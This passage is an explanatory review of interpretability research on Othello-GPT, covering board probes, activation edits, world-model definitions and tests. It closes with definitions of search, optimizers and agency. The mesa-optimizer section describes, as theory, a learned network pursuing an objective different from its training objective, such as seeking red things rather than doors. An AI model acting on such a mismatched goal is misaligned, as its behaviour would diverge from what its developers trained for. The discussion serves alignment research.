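They also tried editing the network's record of which discs the latest move had flipped. They picked a disc that had just flipped and subtracted its "flipped" direction, as if the disc had kept its old colour. Average errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49, so the network makes some use of this record. However, this edit is much less reliable than changing the board directly.

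As with the gradient edit, changing too few layers did not work. Nanda and colleagues suggest that either information from earlier layers remains in the residual stream, where later layers can still use it, or later layers compensate for the edit, as researchers have seen in language models. Nanda adds that the training procedure randomly switched off parts of the network, which encourages it to store the same information in more than one place.

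### Which discs matter for a move

Once a disc can be changed at will, the same technique can show which discs a prediction depends on. Li and colleagues call the result a *latent saliency map*. To explain a predicted move, they change the squares of the internal board one at a time and record how much the move's probability drops:

saliency of a square = probability before the edit − probability after it.

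For C4 in the original position, the map should highlight D4, the white disc that the move traps, and E4, the black disc at the other end of the line. Flipping any other disc leaves C4 legal.

For the synthetic model, the maps showed high values for the squares that make a move legal and, in almost all cases, lower values elsewhere. When a move traps several discs in a line, only the disc next to the move's square stands out, as the rules imply. Suppose Black can play H5 because White holds B5 to G5 and Black holds A5. If G5 turns black, H5 no longer traps anything along the row. If E5 turns black instead, the move still traps F5 and G5, so it remains legal. The maps can miss squares that matter for a similar reason. If a move traps discs along two lines, breaking either line leaves the move legal, so no single edit reveals what the move depends on.

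The championship model's maps were less tidy. The squares that make the move legal usually had high values, but so did many others. Li and colleagues attribute this to strategy, since strong players choose moves by looking at the whole board. That is plausible, because the rules alone can't explain which legal moves experts prefer. But the championship model also has a less accurate internal board, and editing an inaccurate board could produce scattered effects too. Even if strategy is the cause, the maps show only that the prediction depends on discs now on the board. Either rules of thumb about good positions or looking ahead would produce this dependence.

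### Boards that can be read but not edited

Accurate probes do not guarantee successful edits. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own Othello networks with one to eight layers. For each edit, they took a position and two possible next moves, A and B. They ran the network on move B, changed one layer's activations to encode the board after move A, and checked whether the network's scores now resembled those it gives after move A.

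In the eight-layer network, editing the board worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits in the last two layers had no effect on the predictions, although the linear probes were 99.5% accurate there. The one-layer networks also contained a linear board, and even the smallest of them made legal moves about 95% of the time, but editing their boards did not steer their moves. A network with four layers and one attention head per layer behaved much like the full-sized one.

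Changing the board in late layers probably fails because the network has already used it by then. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, found more direct evidence for this in another eight-layer Othello network. They trained a small network to produce the activations that go with any given board, and used it to overwrite the whole activation vector at one layer. This gave good predictions only after layers 4 and 5. They also blocked later layers from using information from earlier positions in the move list. Blocking this from layer 7 on raised the prediction loss by only 0.013, on a loss of about 2.03. Blocking it from layer 6 on raised the loss by 0.076, and from layer 5 or earlier, by more than 0.258. The network seems to assemble the board from the moves in its first five layers and work out the legal moves in the remaining ones. This would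 explain why overwriting the board fails both in earlier layers, when the network is still assembling it, and in later ones, when the network has already used it.

The same explanation may apply to the one-layer networks. An edit made after the single layer can affect only the final scoring step, so its failure does not show that the layer did not use the board.

Hazineh and colleagues suggest that the network may rely on surface statistics late in the game, since few continuations remain. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30 on, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the fully correct board. But when they edited several layers in positions after move 30, the average number of errors still fell from 1.99 to 0.11. The network therefore still uses its internal board in late positions, though it may also have a shortcut for them.

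### Simpler rules make the board harder to edit

Brodjian and colleagues asked whether the rules of the game affect how well edits work. They trained networks in the same way, with the same architecture, on standard Othello and three simpler games. In the first, players may place a disc next to any disc of their own colour, including diagonally, and trapped discs still flip. The second has the same placement rule but no flipping. The third has the standard Othello placement rule and no flipping. Every game of this third kind fills the same checkerboard in a different order, so each square can hold only one colour.

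Each network was tested on 1,000 positions after 20 moves, with the colour of one disc outside the four central squares changed in each position. The *edit index* covers only the squares whose legality should change. It runs from −1, when the prediction perfectly matches the old board, to +1, when it perfectly matches the new one. *Edit fidelity* scores the whole prediction, with 1 for a perfect result and 0 for no improvement over leaving the network alone. An edit counts as successful if its index is at least +0.4 and its fidelity is at least 0.25.

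The table gives the edit index for three methods: a linear edit at one layer, a gradient edit like that of Li and colleagues, and overwriting the whole vector. Probe skill measures how much better a linear probe does than always guessing each square's most common state, and a perfect probe scores 1.

| Game | Probe skill | Linear edit | Gradient edit | Overwriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
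| Adjacent placement, flipping | 0.947 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
| Adjacent placement, no flipping | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, no flipping | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |

The two games with the easiest boards to read also have the hardest boards to edit. All three methods work on standard Othello, only overwriting works when placement is simpler, and none works reliably when discs don't flip. Some of the failing scores in the middle two rows vary considerably between training runs, but the successful scores are stable.

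On standard Othello, Brodjian and colleagues determined by exhaustive search that 441 of the edited boards were reachable and 555 were not. Each method did about equally well on both groups, so unreachable boards do not explain the pattern.

Their explanation uses the idea of a *causal state*, the least that a predictor must remember about the past to predict as well as possible. Two histories *h* and *h*′ belong to the same causal state if

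P(future | *h*) = P(future | *h*′).

If two move histories allow the same future moves, a predictor can discard the differences between them without predicting any worse. In the checkerboard game, a square's colour adds no information beyond whether the square is occupied. A probe can still recover the colour perfectly from which squares are occupied. But the network doesn't need to store colour separately, so there may be no separate colour representation to edit. The training games also never show what would follow if a square held the other colour, so the network had no way to learn the answer needed to pass the test.

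This accounts well for the checkerboard game but less well for adjacent placement without flipping, where a disc's colour still affects which moves are legal, so perfect prediction depends on it. In that game, though, the colours follow more easily from the moves, because a disc keeps the colour of whoever placed it. A linear probe on the list of moves alone recovers the board as well as one on the network's activations. A transformer can consult the whole list at every step, so it may never need to gather the colours in one place. However, when Brodjian and colleagues fitted the overwriting method to a single move number, its edit index for this game rose to +0.86, though the method then failed when the other player was to move.

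They tested the general idea in a second environment, in which a network predicts the next view of two discs moving across a plane. With the original training, linear and gradient edits of the discs' positions failed. They then changed the training so that the network had to fix its activations before it received the angle of the next view. In a version with eight-pixel views, this raised the edit index from +0.21 to +0.55 for linear edits and from −0.07 to +0.42 for gradient edits. The improvement disappeared when the network could still access the earlier views after receiving the angle. So whether a network forms an editable state seems to depend on whether its task forces it to summarize the past.

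### Two sets of rules in one network

*MetaOthello* examines what happens to the internal board when one network learns two games. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line. In another, trapped discs disappear from the board, and players may place discs next to their own. The same list of moves can therefore be legal in two games but lead to different boards.

In networks trained on standard Othello and one of these variants, probes trained on either game could edit the other game's board nearly as well as its own probes could, so the networks did not keep two unrelated boards in separate places. In the network trained on the outermost-flip variant, the researchers traced the choice between the two sets of rules to a small group of components in layers 4 and 5. They tested these components on move lists that were legal in both games, measuring only the probability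 the network gave to next moves that were legal in just one. Standard Othello's moves initially received 48% of this probability. Pushing the components one way raised the share to 68%, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 1%.

The disappearing-disc variant gave a different result. Only about one in a million random games of that variant is still legal in standard Othello after ten moves. When a longer list of moves was legal in both games, the network behaved as if the moves came from standard Othello and largely ignored the variant's board. At layer 5, a probe read the standard board with about 99% accuracy and the variant's board with 67%. Pushing layer 2 toward the variant raised accuracy on the variant's board to 77%. This fits the idea that networks maintain a representation only as far as it helps with prediction.

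### What a successful edit establishes

Editing a network's activations may put it into a state that never occurs naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that several common editing methods do this in practice. For example, suppose a network's natural activations fill a circle of radius *r*. Combining the horizontal coordinate of one point in the circle with the vertical coordinate of another can produce a point outside the circle, as far as *r*√2 from its centre. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers. But it can also activate pathways that ordinary inputs don't, and such a pathway may even produce the output that the researcher hoped for.

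An accident of this kind is unlikely to explain the Othello results. How turning over a disc changes the legal moves depends on what surrounds it, and the network found the exact set of legal moves in the great majority of 2,000 positions. Any hidden pathway that did this would have to combine the edited disc with the rest of the encoded board. An accident is also less likely because two very different methods of editing, gradient descent and adding one vector, gave nearly the same error rates. In ordinary play, the network may still reach its predictions by other routes as well.

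A successful edit thus shows that Othello-GPT uses a board-like variable for this prediction. Part of its activations represents the contents of a square, and later layers combine this with information about other squares to determine the next legal moves. The edit does not show that the network uses only the board, or that it computed the board by applying the rules move by move.

The edit also doesn't carry over to the next move. Suppose that, after the edit to D4, Black plays D2, which is legal only on the edited board. The network then receives the list "E3, D3, D2", which doesn't show that D4 was ever black. Brodjian and colleagues measured this effect in their world of moving discs. Their edit moved a disc in the next predicted view, with an index of +0.61, but one step later the index fell to −0.63 because the network went back to the original history.

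## What a world model is, and how much of one Othello-GPT has

Whether an editable board counts as a *world model* depends on what the term means, and researchers use it in at least three senses.

In the weakest sense, a world model is a record of the current state. For the position in the first section, it would contain the facts that D4 is white and C4 is empty, but nothing about what a move would change. A stronger sense adds the dynamics, a rule δ that takes a state *s* and a move *a* and gives the next state:

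*s*′ = δ(*s*, *a*).

Given the same board and the move C4, δ produces a board with a black disc on D4. In the strongest sense, a world model is a simulator that can apply δ repeatedly to moves nobody has made. Before Black moves, it could produce the board after C4 and a reply by White, then the board after C2 and a reply, for another process to compare.

People who build planning systems usually use the term in one of its stronger senses. In September 2025 Quanta Magazine compared a world model to a snow globe that an AI system carries inside itself and uses to evaluate decisions before acting on them. The psychologist Kenneth Craik similarly thought that the human mind anticipates events with "small-scale models" of reality. But neuroscientists have found cells in the rat's brain that help the animal navigate, and these are closer to a map than to a simulator.

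Li, Viégas and Wattenberg review these uses in their 2025 paper and choose the weakest. They take the term "map-type" model from Jacob Andreas's 2024 essay *Language models, world models, and human model-building*, which also describes models that simulate. Their own definition is meant to make the map type testable.

### A definition that experiments can test

The definition splits a network's computation in two and asks what the activations in between contain. Applied to Othello-GPT, its parts are as follows.

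| Symbol | General meaning | In Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| W | the world | the game in progress |
| α | observation | writing down the moves |
| X | input | the list of moves |
| f₁ | first part of the network | the early layers |
| Z | activations in between | one vector for each move in the list |
| f₂ | rest of the network | the later layers |
| Y | output | 60 scores for the next move |
| M | a simplified world | 64 squares, each mine, theirs or empty |
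| φ | modelling function, from W to M | looking at the discs from the mover's side |
| g | reading function, from Z to M | the linear probe |

The network contains the world model M if, for every state *w* of the world,

g(f₁(α(*w*))) = φ(*w*).

Looking at the discs must give the same result for the 64 squares as writing down the moves, running the early layers and applying the probe. Both φ and g must also be simple, because a complicated enough g could replay the game by itself, and nearly any network would then qualify. In Othello-GPT, the two methods agree on about 99% of squares. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg accept approximate agreement, but they add that when agreement is only approximate, a network may be combining a world model with miscellaneous heuristics, and they think Othello-GPT does so.

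Three further conditions exclude trivial cases. A world model is *learned* if no equally simple function recovers it directly from the input. Counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear model of gender and of countries and their capitals, so finding these in a language model's activations doesn't prove that the network learned them. Othello-GPT's board meets this condition, because Garg's linear classifiers recovered it far less accurately from a record of who played where than from the activations. The board in the simplified game with adjacent placement and no flipping would fail, since a linear probe recovers it equally well from the list of moves.

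A world model is *emergent* if no simple function recovers it from the output. (Here the word does not refer to abilities that appear suddenly during training.) A network that judges whether a review is favourable will unsurprisingly contain that judgement, which is not emergent because the output already gives it. Othello-GPT outputs legal moves, which leave much of the board undetermined. For example, any of 16 different lines of discs can make H5 legal, so its legality alone does not determine who owns G5.

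Finally, a world model is *causal* if it affects what the network does. It is causally complete if M alone determines the whole output, and partly causal if M determines only some aspect of it. The edits described in the previous section show that Othello-GPT's world model is partly causal, because it determines which moves the network predicts as legal. The synthetic model could in principle have a causally complete world model, since the ideal prediction for random games depends only on the board, but no experiment has shown that it does.

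In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to read the board from Othello-GPT's activations after the sixth layer. The probes were 99.4% accurate. The researchers then removed the directions those probes used and trained new probes on what remained. The new probes were right 33% of the time, no better than guessing among three states. So at that stage the network holds no second linear copy of the board.

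The definition concerns the inside of a network, so perfect behaviour alone does not satisfy it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg give the example of a tic-tac-toe program that looks up every sequence of moves in a table. It would predict each next board without error, yet they find it unhelpful to say that it has a model of the game. Their definition also leaves out the effects of actions, so a network can meet all its conditions without containing δ. They name a joint definition of states, actions and results as an important extension.

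### Why the network cannot update a finished board

Whether Othello-GPT contains anything like δ depends on how it computes the board. Eight layers are too few to update the board once for every move of a game, because in each layer the vector for a move can draw only on what the previous layer computed for that move and earlier ones. Suppose the board after move 20 is finished in layer 5. The vector for move 21 can first use that board in layer 6, so the board after move 21 is finished in layer 6 at the earliest. The board after move 22 can then be finished no earlier than layer 7, and the board after move 23 no earlier than layer 8, the last layer.

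A commenter on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that anything the network carries over from earlier moves to compute the present board must be only partly computed. The network cannot have a single component that works out all the flips, because that component would need its own past results as input. The commenter suggested that in Othello-GPT, "partly computed" seems to mean probably true but not certain.

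### A neuron for one line of the board

Lin and colleagues tried to reverse-engineer both stages of the computation, from moves to board and from board to legal moves. They looked mostly at single *neurons*. Each layer ends with 2,048 neurons, and each neuron takes a weighted sum of the residual stream, applies a nonlinear function, and adds the result back to the stream along its own direction.

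Othello-GPT has a simple way of tracking which squares are occupied. When a player has just filled a square, a neuron for that square fires in the first layer. One attention head brings in information about the square filled one move ago, and another about the square filled two moves ago. Lin and colleagues conjecture that other heads handle older moves.

Ownership is harder, and their main example is neuron 421 in the second layer. It follows this rule:

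If A4 was just played, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then shift B4, C4 and D4 toward "theirs".

The rule is right when a disc on A4 traps discs on B4 and C4 against a disc on D4, one of the four central squares, which are always occupied. The discs on B4, C4 and D4 then all belong to the player who has just moved, so they are "theirs" for the next player. Lin and colleagues also traced how the neuron comes to respond to B4. Three attention heads in the first layer carry information about whether B4 appears earlier in the list. If it doesn't, another neuron activates and suppresses neuron 421.

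But the rule tests only whether B4 and C4 are occupied, and A4 may have been legal because of some other line. The neuron can then make the network's representation of the board less accurate. Later layers correct these errors, so the network takes longer to get the affected squares right. The same neuron also doesn't apply the rule elsewhere on the board. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, the working note behind this example, began with one square at one move in one game. It hypothesizes, but does not verify, that the network computes the whole board by adding up many small circuits of this kind.

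### Neurons for legal moves

The evidence is broader for the later stage. Across all squares, directions and lengths, 1,036 patterns of discs make a move legal. Lin and colleagues treated each neuron as a detector that is either on or off, and compared it with the patterns on 60,000 boards. They found 610 neurons that each detected some group of patterns with an F1 score above 0.99 out of 1.

At this standard, neurons in the fifth to seventh layers that each served a single move covered 75.2% of all patterns. With a threshold of 0.9 and no restriction to single moves, coverage rose to 90.6%. These figures may slightly understate coverage, because the total of 1,036 patterns includes 76 for moves onto the four central squares, where nobody can ever play. If the percentages use that total, the stricter figure corresponds to about 81% of the patterns for playable squares.

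Switching off pattern neurons in the fourth to seventh layers lowered the probability of the corresponding move by an average of 1.5% and hardly changed the probabilities of other moves. Switching them off in the last layer raised the corresponding move's probability by 15%. The last layer's pattern neurons therefore lower the probability of legal moves. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the random training games, in which every legal move is equally likely, so the model should not favor any of them.

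They also found "clock neurons", which respond to the move number more than to the moves themselves. These neurons could help the model predict legal moves, because edge and corner squares are rarely legal early in a game.

In an interim report, Lin and colleagues gave their best guess that Othello-GPT computes the board with "a bag of independent heuristics", though they could not rule out that the network also contains one compact algorithm. They also worried that Othello-GPT is far too large for its task. With 25 million parameters, it can store many special rules that a smaller network, or a language model with much more to learn, might not have room for.

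### How far the rules reach

Singh and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, automated the search. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict how active the neuron would be. Each prediction used at most four yes-or-no questions about the board, the latest move and the latest flips. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in the sixth layer, the tree accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activity. The network still predicted legal moves well when they replaced such neurons with the corresponding trees, but did much worse when they removed the neurons.

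Singh and colleagues also ran a finer test of whether the neurons do what their trees describe. For each of the 60 playable squares, they chose one pattern that makes a move there legal, such as a diagonal, and switched off the neurons whose trees matched it. They then compared positions where that pattern made the move legal (the targeted cases) with positions where a different line did (the control cases). Outside the central 4 × 4 area, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of the targeted cases and 8% of the control cases. So the neurons do contribute to predicting moves made legal by the patterns in their trees. But in most of the targeted cases the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, and Singh and colleagues infer that other mechanisms are also involved.

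Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, found one such mechanism in the attention heads. Most heads draw on the moves of only one player, which lets them copy ownership forward correctly even though the label of an unflipped disc reverses with every move. According to Maar, the heads take a kind of weighted average of a disc's past colours, giving more weight to recent moves and the most to a move that flipped the disc. In one game, the network still represented D3 as white at move 18, though the disc had turned black at move 16. At move 19, attention in the second layer brought in the earlier flip and corrected the square.

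This gets around the limit on sequential updates. The network can't pass on finished boards, but each layer can improve its draft of the board by using the previous layer's drafts for earlier moves. Maar's measurements fit this account, since in every layer the board is very accurate up to some point in the game and less accurate after it. The account is only approximate, as a simplified version of it reproduced the attention layers' effect on occupied squares 82% of the time.

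Maar also tested the rule neurons directly. He defined a set of flipping rules, each specifying a direction, the number of discs to flip and the disc at the far end, and matched neurons to them. At each move he kept only the neurons whose rules applied and set all others to their average activity. If the neurons he kept did the flipping, the right discs should still have flipped. But the network did no better than with every neuron set to its average, except in later layers, where so many neurons matched some rule that few were set to their average. Maar called this mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons carry out interpretable rules. He added that he had tried only one kind of rule, had matched neurons to rules rather loosely, and might have had a bug in his code.

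The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the positive results come mainly from the stage that turns the board into legal moves, and Maar's negative result concerns the flips. Singh and colleagues likewise describe the earlier layers as building the board in a distributed way. The A4 neuron does implement a flipping rule, but nobody has shown that such single-neuron rules account for most of the board.

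### Local rules as an algorithm written out in full

"Heuristics" suggests something less than knowledge of the rules. Another commenter on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* objected that any fast parallel computation looks like a mass of local checks when one examines it piece by piece, and took the example of adding two binary numbers. By hand, one works from right to left and carries. A circuit can instead compute every carry at once, using this rule:

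A column receives a carry if some column to its right contains two 1s and every column in between contains at least one 1.

Built as a circuit, the rule becomes a long list of separate conditions, one for each pair of columns, and no single component adds anything. The test for a legal move in Othello has the same form:

A move on an empty square is legal if, in at least one direction, one or more enemy discs fill every space between that square and one of the player's own discs.

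Writing this sentence out for every square, direction and distance gives the list of patterns that Lin and colleagues counted. A network with an accurate detector for each pattern would be applying the rule of Othello without loops. The commenter borrowed a criterion from the theory of circuits, where a family of circuits counts as an algorithm if one short program can generate all of them. By analogy, a set of local rules is a crisp algorithm if a short description can generate it.

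The two stages differ by this criterion. The pattern neurons resemble the unrolled rule, with gaps. Neuron 421 does not, because it tests whether B4 and C4 are occupied, while the correct rule would test who owns them. It is a heuristic in the ordinary sense, a shortcut that is often right but needs correcting when wrong. A reply in the same discussion suggested that such shortcuts may be close to the best this architecture can do.

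Either way, the result is a board. The definition by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg sets conditions on what the activations contain and what depends on them, but not on how tidily the early layers compute the board. A messy calculation still matters because it may fail on unusual games.

### Different games that reach the same board

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) look for such failures using only the network's predictions. They treat the world as a finite set of states with rules for moving between them. They prove that a network that always gave exactly the right set of next moves would also get every longer continuation right. But a network can score almost perfectly on next moves and still have almost no world model.

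Their example is a game with seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, in which players drop discs until the board is full. A predictor that gives each column a probability of one seventh, whatever the board looks like, names a legal move in more than 99% of states. It can name an illegal move only once a column is full. One may have to look many moves ahead to tell two states apart.

Vafa and colleagues therefore compare whole continuations. They say that a network *accepts* a continuation if it gives each move in it a probability above 1%. Their tests ask:

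- **Compression:** if two lists of moves lead to the same board, does the network accept the same continuations after both?
- **Distinction:** if two lists lead to different boards, does the network find the continuations that are legal after one and illegal after the other? Recall is the share of these that it finds, and precision is the share of the differences it draws that are real.

In the compression test, they sampled 30 continuations for each pair of lists, all of which the network accepted after one list, and counted a failure if it rejected even one of them after the other list. They ran the tests on both of the original Othello networks.

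| Network | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship model | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Synthetic model | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The synthetic model is nearly perfect, but an accurate probe does not guarantee such results. In the same paper, a linear probe could read the current intersection 99% of the time from the activations of a network trained on random routes through Manhattan, yet that network scored only 0.50 on compression.

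The championship model's score of zero is harder to interpret. Strong players avoid many legal moves, so a good predictor of their play should often give a legal move a probability below 1%. The order of moves may also reveal something about the players, and then even an ideal predictor would make different predictions after two move sequences that lead to the same board. Vafa and colleagues also drew the boards for the compression test from random games, which differ greatly from the games this network learned from.

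Another of their experiments avoids most of these problems because it counts only illegal moves. They let each network play out games, but sometimes replaced its chosen move with a random legal one. When they replaced a tenth of the moves, 97% of the synthetic model's games stayed legal to the end, compared with 5% of the championship model's. Even when they replaced only one move in a hundred, a third of the championship model's games included an illegal move. Its board therefore seems reliable, at best, in the kind of game that strong players produce. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call a world model that holds only for part of the world *local*, and they suspect that general-purpose systems will have only this kind.

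### Learning something new about the board

A world model should also help with new tasks. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by training a network further on a small invented task and watching how it generalizes. In their best-known example, a transformer predicted the orbits of planets almost perfectly. When they trained it further to predict gravitational forces, its answers implied a different, nonsensical law of gravity for each sample of solar systems.

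For Othello they used networks of their own, including a 12-layer transformer whose top prediction was legal 99.9% of the time. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the network on 100 labelled lists of moves, then repeated this with 100 sets of labels. If the network generalizes by way of the board, it should always give the same label to two lists that lead to the same board, and often give different labels to lists that lead to different boards. An advantage over probes is that the method doesn't depend on whether the network encodes discs as black and white or as mine and theirs.

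In the table, 1 is a perfect score and 0 is uninformative.

| Transformer | Same board, same label | Different boards, different labels |
|---|---|---|
| Not trained on Othello before | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Trained on Othello before | 0.70 | 0.62 |

Learning Othello first did not make the network better at treating equal boards alike, and it made the network worse at separating different ones. Among pairs of different boards, the network separated those with different legal moves better (0.63) than those with the same legal moves (0.46). Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network generalizes by the set of legal next moves more than by the board itself.

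That would fit the explanation by Brodjian and colleagues that a network keeps only what its predictions require. But the low score for separating boards is weaker evidence than it seems. Random labels don't depend on how similar two boards are, yet a network that represented all 64 squares perfectly would still tend to give the same label to two boards that differ by one disc, because their activations would be almost identical. The score of 0.70 for equal boards is stronger evidence, because it means that the network learned during further training to use something besides the board, perhaps the order of the moves, which the activations also reflect.

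The same paper contains results that point the other way. Vafa and colleagues also trained the networks on three real properties of the board.

| Question | Not trained on Othello before | Trained on Othello before |
|---|---|---|
| Who has more discs? | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Does Black have more discs in the top half or the bottom half? | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Where does Black stand on the edge squares? | 96.7% | 99.6% |

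None of these can be worked out from the list of legal moves, so the transformer must have retained much of the board. It can use this information for a new purpose when the training data require it, although it does not rely on the board by default.

### State, dynamics and simulation

The synthetic model still has a "world model" in the weakest sense. Its record of the current state is learned, emergent and causal, and it works even on games that strong players would never play.

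The middle sense fits Othello-GPT only as a description of its behaviour. Adding any legal move to the list changes the network's predictions as δ requires, which is why it passes the tests of compression and distinction. But inside the network, researchers have found a mixture of averaged drafts and rules tied to particular squares, and no component that takes a board and a move and returns the next board. The mixture starts from the list of moves each time, which is also why an edited disc does not stay edited after the next move.

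As for the strongest sense, an outside program could use Othello-GPT as a simulator. Without containing any rules of Othello, the program could add C4 to the list of moves, read White's legal replies from the network's output, add one of them, and continue through as much of the game tree as needed. The program would choose which moves to try and make any comparison of the results. None of the experiments on the internal board tests whether the network does anything similar within a single prediction.

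## What internal search and goals are, and how they have been detected

An outside program that tried out moves on Othello-GPT would list the legal moves, score what follows from each, and play the best. In symbols:

best move = argmax over *a* of U(δ(*s*, *a*)).

Here δ is again the rule that gives the next state, U scores each state, and argmax picks the move with the highest score.

A world model can supply δ, which is right or wrong about Othello in a way that U is not. A player who wants to lose needs the same δ as a player who wants to win, but a different U. In this sense a world model is descriptive and a planner is normative. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, makes the same distinction, treating the policy and the reward as separate components that use a world model's predictions. Its example of a model without a planner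 is a weather emulator, which can simulate the atmosphere many steps ahead without choosing anything.

*Search* means generating candidates, evaluating them and choosing one based on the evaluations. *Lookahead* means computing future states or moves to choose the present move. Either can occur without the other. A chess player who follows one promising line before playing it has looked ahead without comparing lines. Picking the cheapest flight from a list is search without lookahead, because it requires no prediction. A *planner* chooses actions by their predicted consequences under an *objective*, or goal, represented by U.

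### Optimizers and mesa-optimizers

Much of the later work relies on the definition of an optimizer in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). Under this definition, a system is an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on some objective function, and if that objective is "explicitly represented within the system".

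Behaviour alone does not show whether a system meets this definition. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no search. Its designer did the searching, so the cap has a purpose but no goal. Similarly, training optimizes image classifiers for low error, but most of them do not optimize anything themselves.

Training can also produce a network that searches. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a *mesa-optimizer* and the training procedure that produced it the *base optimizer*. (*Mesa* is meant as the opposite of *meta*.) A mesa-optimizer is the whole network, not a smaller agent inside it. The base objective is the training loss or reward. The mesa-objective is whatever the network's own search uses to rank its options, so a network that does not search has no mesa-objective.

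The two objectives can differ even when training goes well. In one of the paper's examples, training rewards a program for reaching doors in a maze, and every door is red. A program that seeks doors and a program that seeks red things earn the same reward in training, but not in a maze with blue doors.

Hubinger and colleagues also define a *behavioural objective*, which is the objective a perfect observer would infer from what the system does. Every system has one, but it may be trivial. For example, a bottle cap perfectly optimizes the objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

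On the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger said that optimization is notoriously hard to define and that "Risks from Learned Optimization" had deliberately used a mechanistic definition. The paper concedes in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for the worrying case of a system that coherently pursues an unsafe objective.

### Three programs that play Othello

The position from the first section shows why the definition refers to internals. Black can play five moves, which differ in how many discs they flip and how many replies they leave White:

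| Black's move | Discs flipped | White's legal replies |
|---|---|---|
| C2 | 1 | 6 |
| C3 | 2 | 3 |
| C4 | 1 | 4 |
| C5 | 2 | 3 |
| C6 | 1 | 6 |

Three hypothetical programs play Black. The random program plays each legal move with probability 0.2. The greedy program plays the move that flips the most discs. The cautious program looks one reply ahead and plays the move that leaves White the fewest legal moves. If the greedy and cautious programs break ties by tossing a coin, each plays C3 half the time and C5 half the time, so nobody could tell which of the two was playing from its moves in this position.

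The two programs would behave differently if White had answered E3 with F3 instead of D3. Black could then play C5, D6, F4 or G3. Each of these flips exactly one disc, so the greedy program would choose at random. The cautious program would always play F4, because it leaves White only two replies, compared with five after C5 or D6 and six after G3.

Even so, a program's moves could not prove that it looks ahead, no matter how many positions were tested. A fourth program could store the cautious program's choice for every position and look it up, and it would play identically without searching. Distinguishing these programs requires finding the quantities they compute and checking that changing those quantities changes the move.

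| Program | What it must contain | An edit that would test this |
|---|---|---|
| Random | The present board, and whether each move is legal | Turn D4 black. The program should switch to the moves that are legal on the new board. |
| Greedy | Also a count of flipped discs for each move, and a step that picks the largest | Raise the count for C4 from 1 to 3. The program should play C4. |
| Cautious | Also the board after each move, White's legal replies there, their number, and a step that picks the smallest | On the imagined board after C4, cross out two of White's four replies. The program should play C4, although the real board has not changed. |

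The edits to Othello-GPT in the earlier sections are all of the kind in the first row.

Under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, the greedy and cautious programs are both optimizers, because each scores a list of candidate moves. The greedy program hardly looks ahead, since it can count trapped discs on the present board without constructing the next one. The cautious program's goal consists of the count of White's replies and the instruction to pick the move with the smallest count. Changing "smallest" to "largest" would make the program leave White as many replies as possible, without changing its board or its predictions. If researchers could reverse such a step in a neural network, that would be strong evidence that the network represents an objective explicitly.

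### Whether a system would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a different definition, which does not mention internal search. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe and block the water is not an agent by this definition, because it would not change shape if the pipe were wider.

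Their worked example is a mouse on three squares in a row. It starts in the middle and chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes where it intended with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Choosing right finds the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and choosing left with probability 0.30. Suppose an experimenter now changes the ice so that the mouse usually slips, and lets the mouse learn this over many trials. If it switches to choosing left, its choice depended on what choosing right would achieve. Kenton and colleagues represent this with a causal graph in which the rule governing the mouse's choice depends on the rules governing the ice and the cheese. They give algorithms for recovering such graphs from experiments.

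A thermostat fails the test because, if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room, it would still switch the heater on when the room was cold. The thermostat and its designers, taken together, pass because the designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would cool the room. Kenton and colleagues conclude the same about most networks trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour. The training process adapts to a changed environment, but the finished network generally does not, because its weights are frozen.

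The same program can therefore meet one definition and fail the other. If the rules of Othello changed so that trapped discs no longer flipped, the cautious program would keep simulating flips, because the old rule is part of its code. It is an optimizer by the 2019 definition, but it fails Kenton and colleagues' test. A version that reads the rules from a file would pass if it were given the new file.

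*Discovering Agents* requires the experimenter to say which variables represent ordinary facts and which represent *mechanisms*, the rules for how those facts depend on one another. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that nothing determines this choice. The same causal model can be drawn with or without mechanism variables, and the *Discovering Agents* algorithm finds an agent only when they are included.

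### Doubts about "search"

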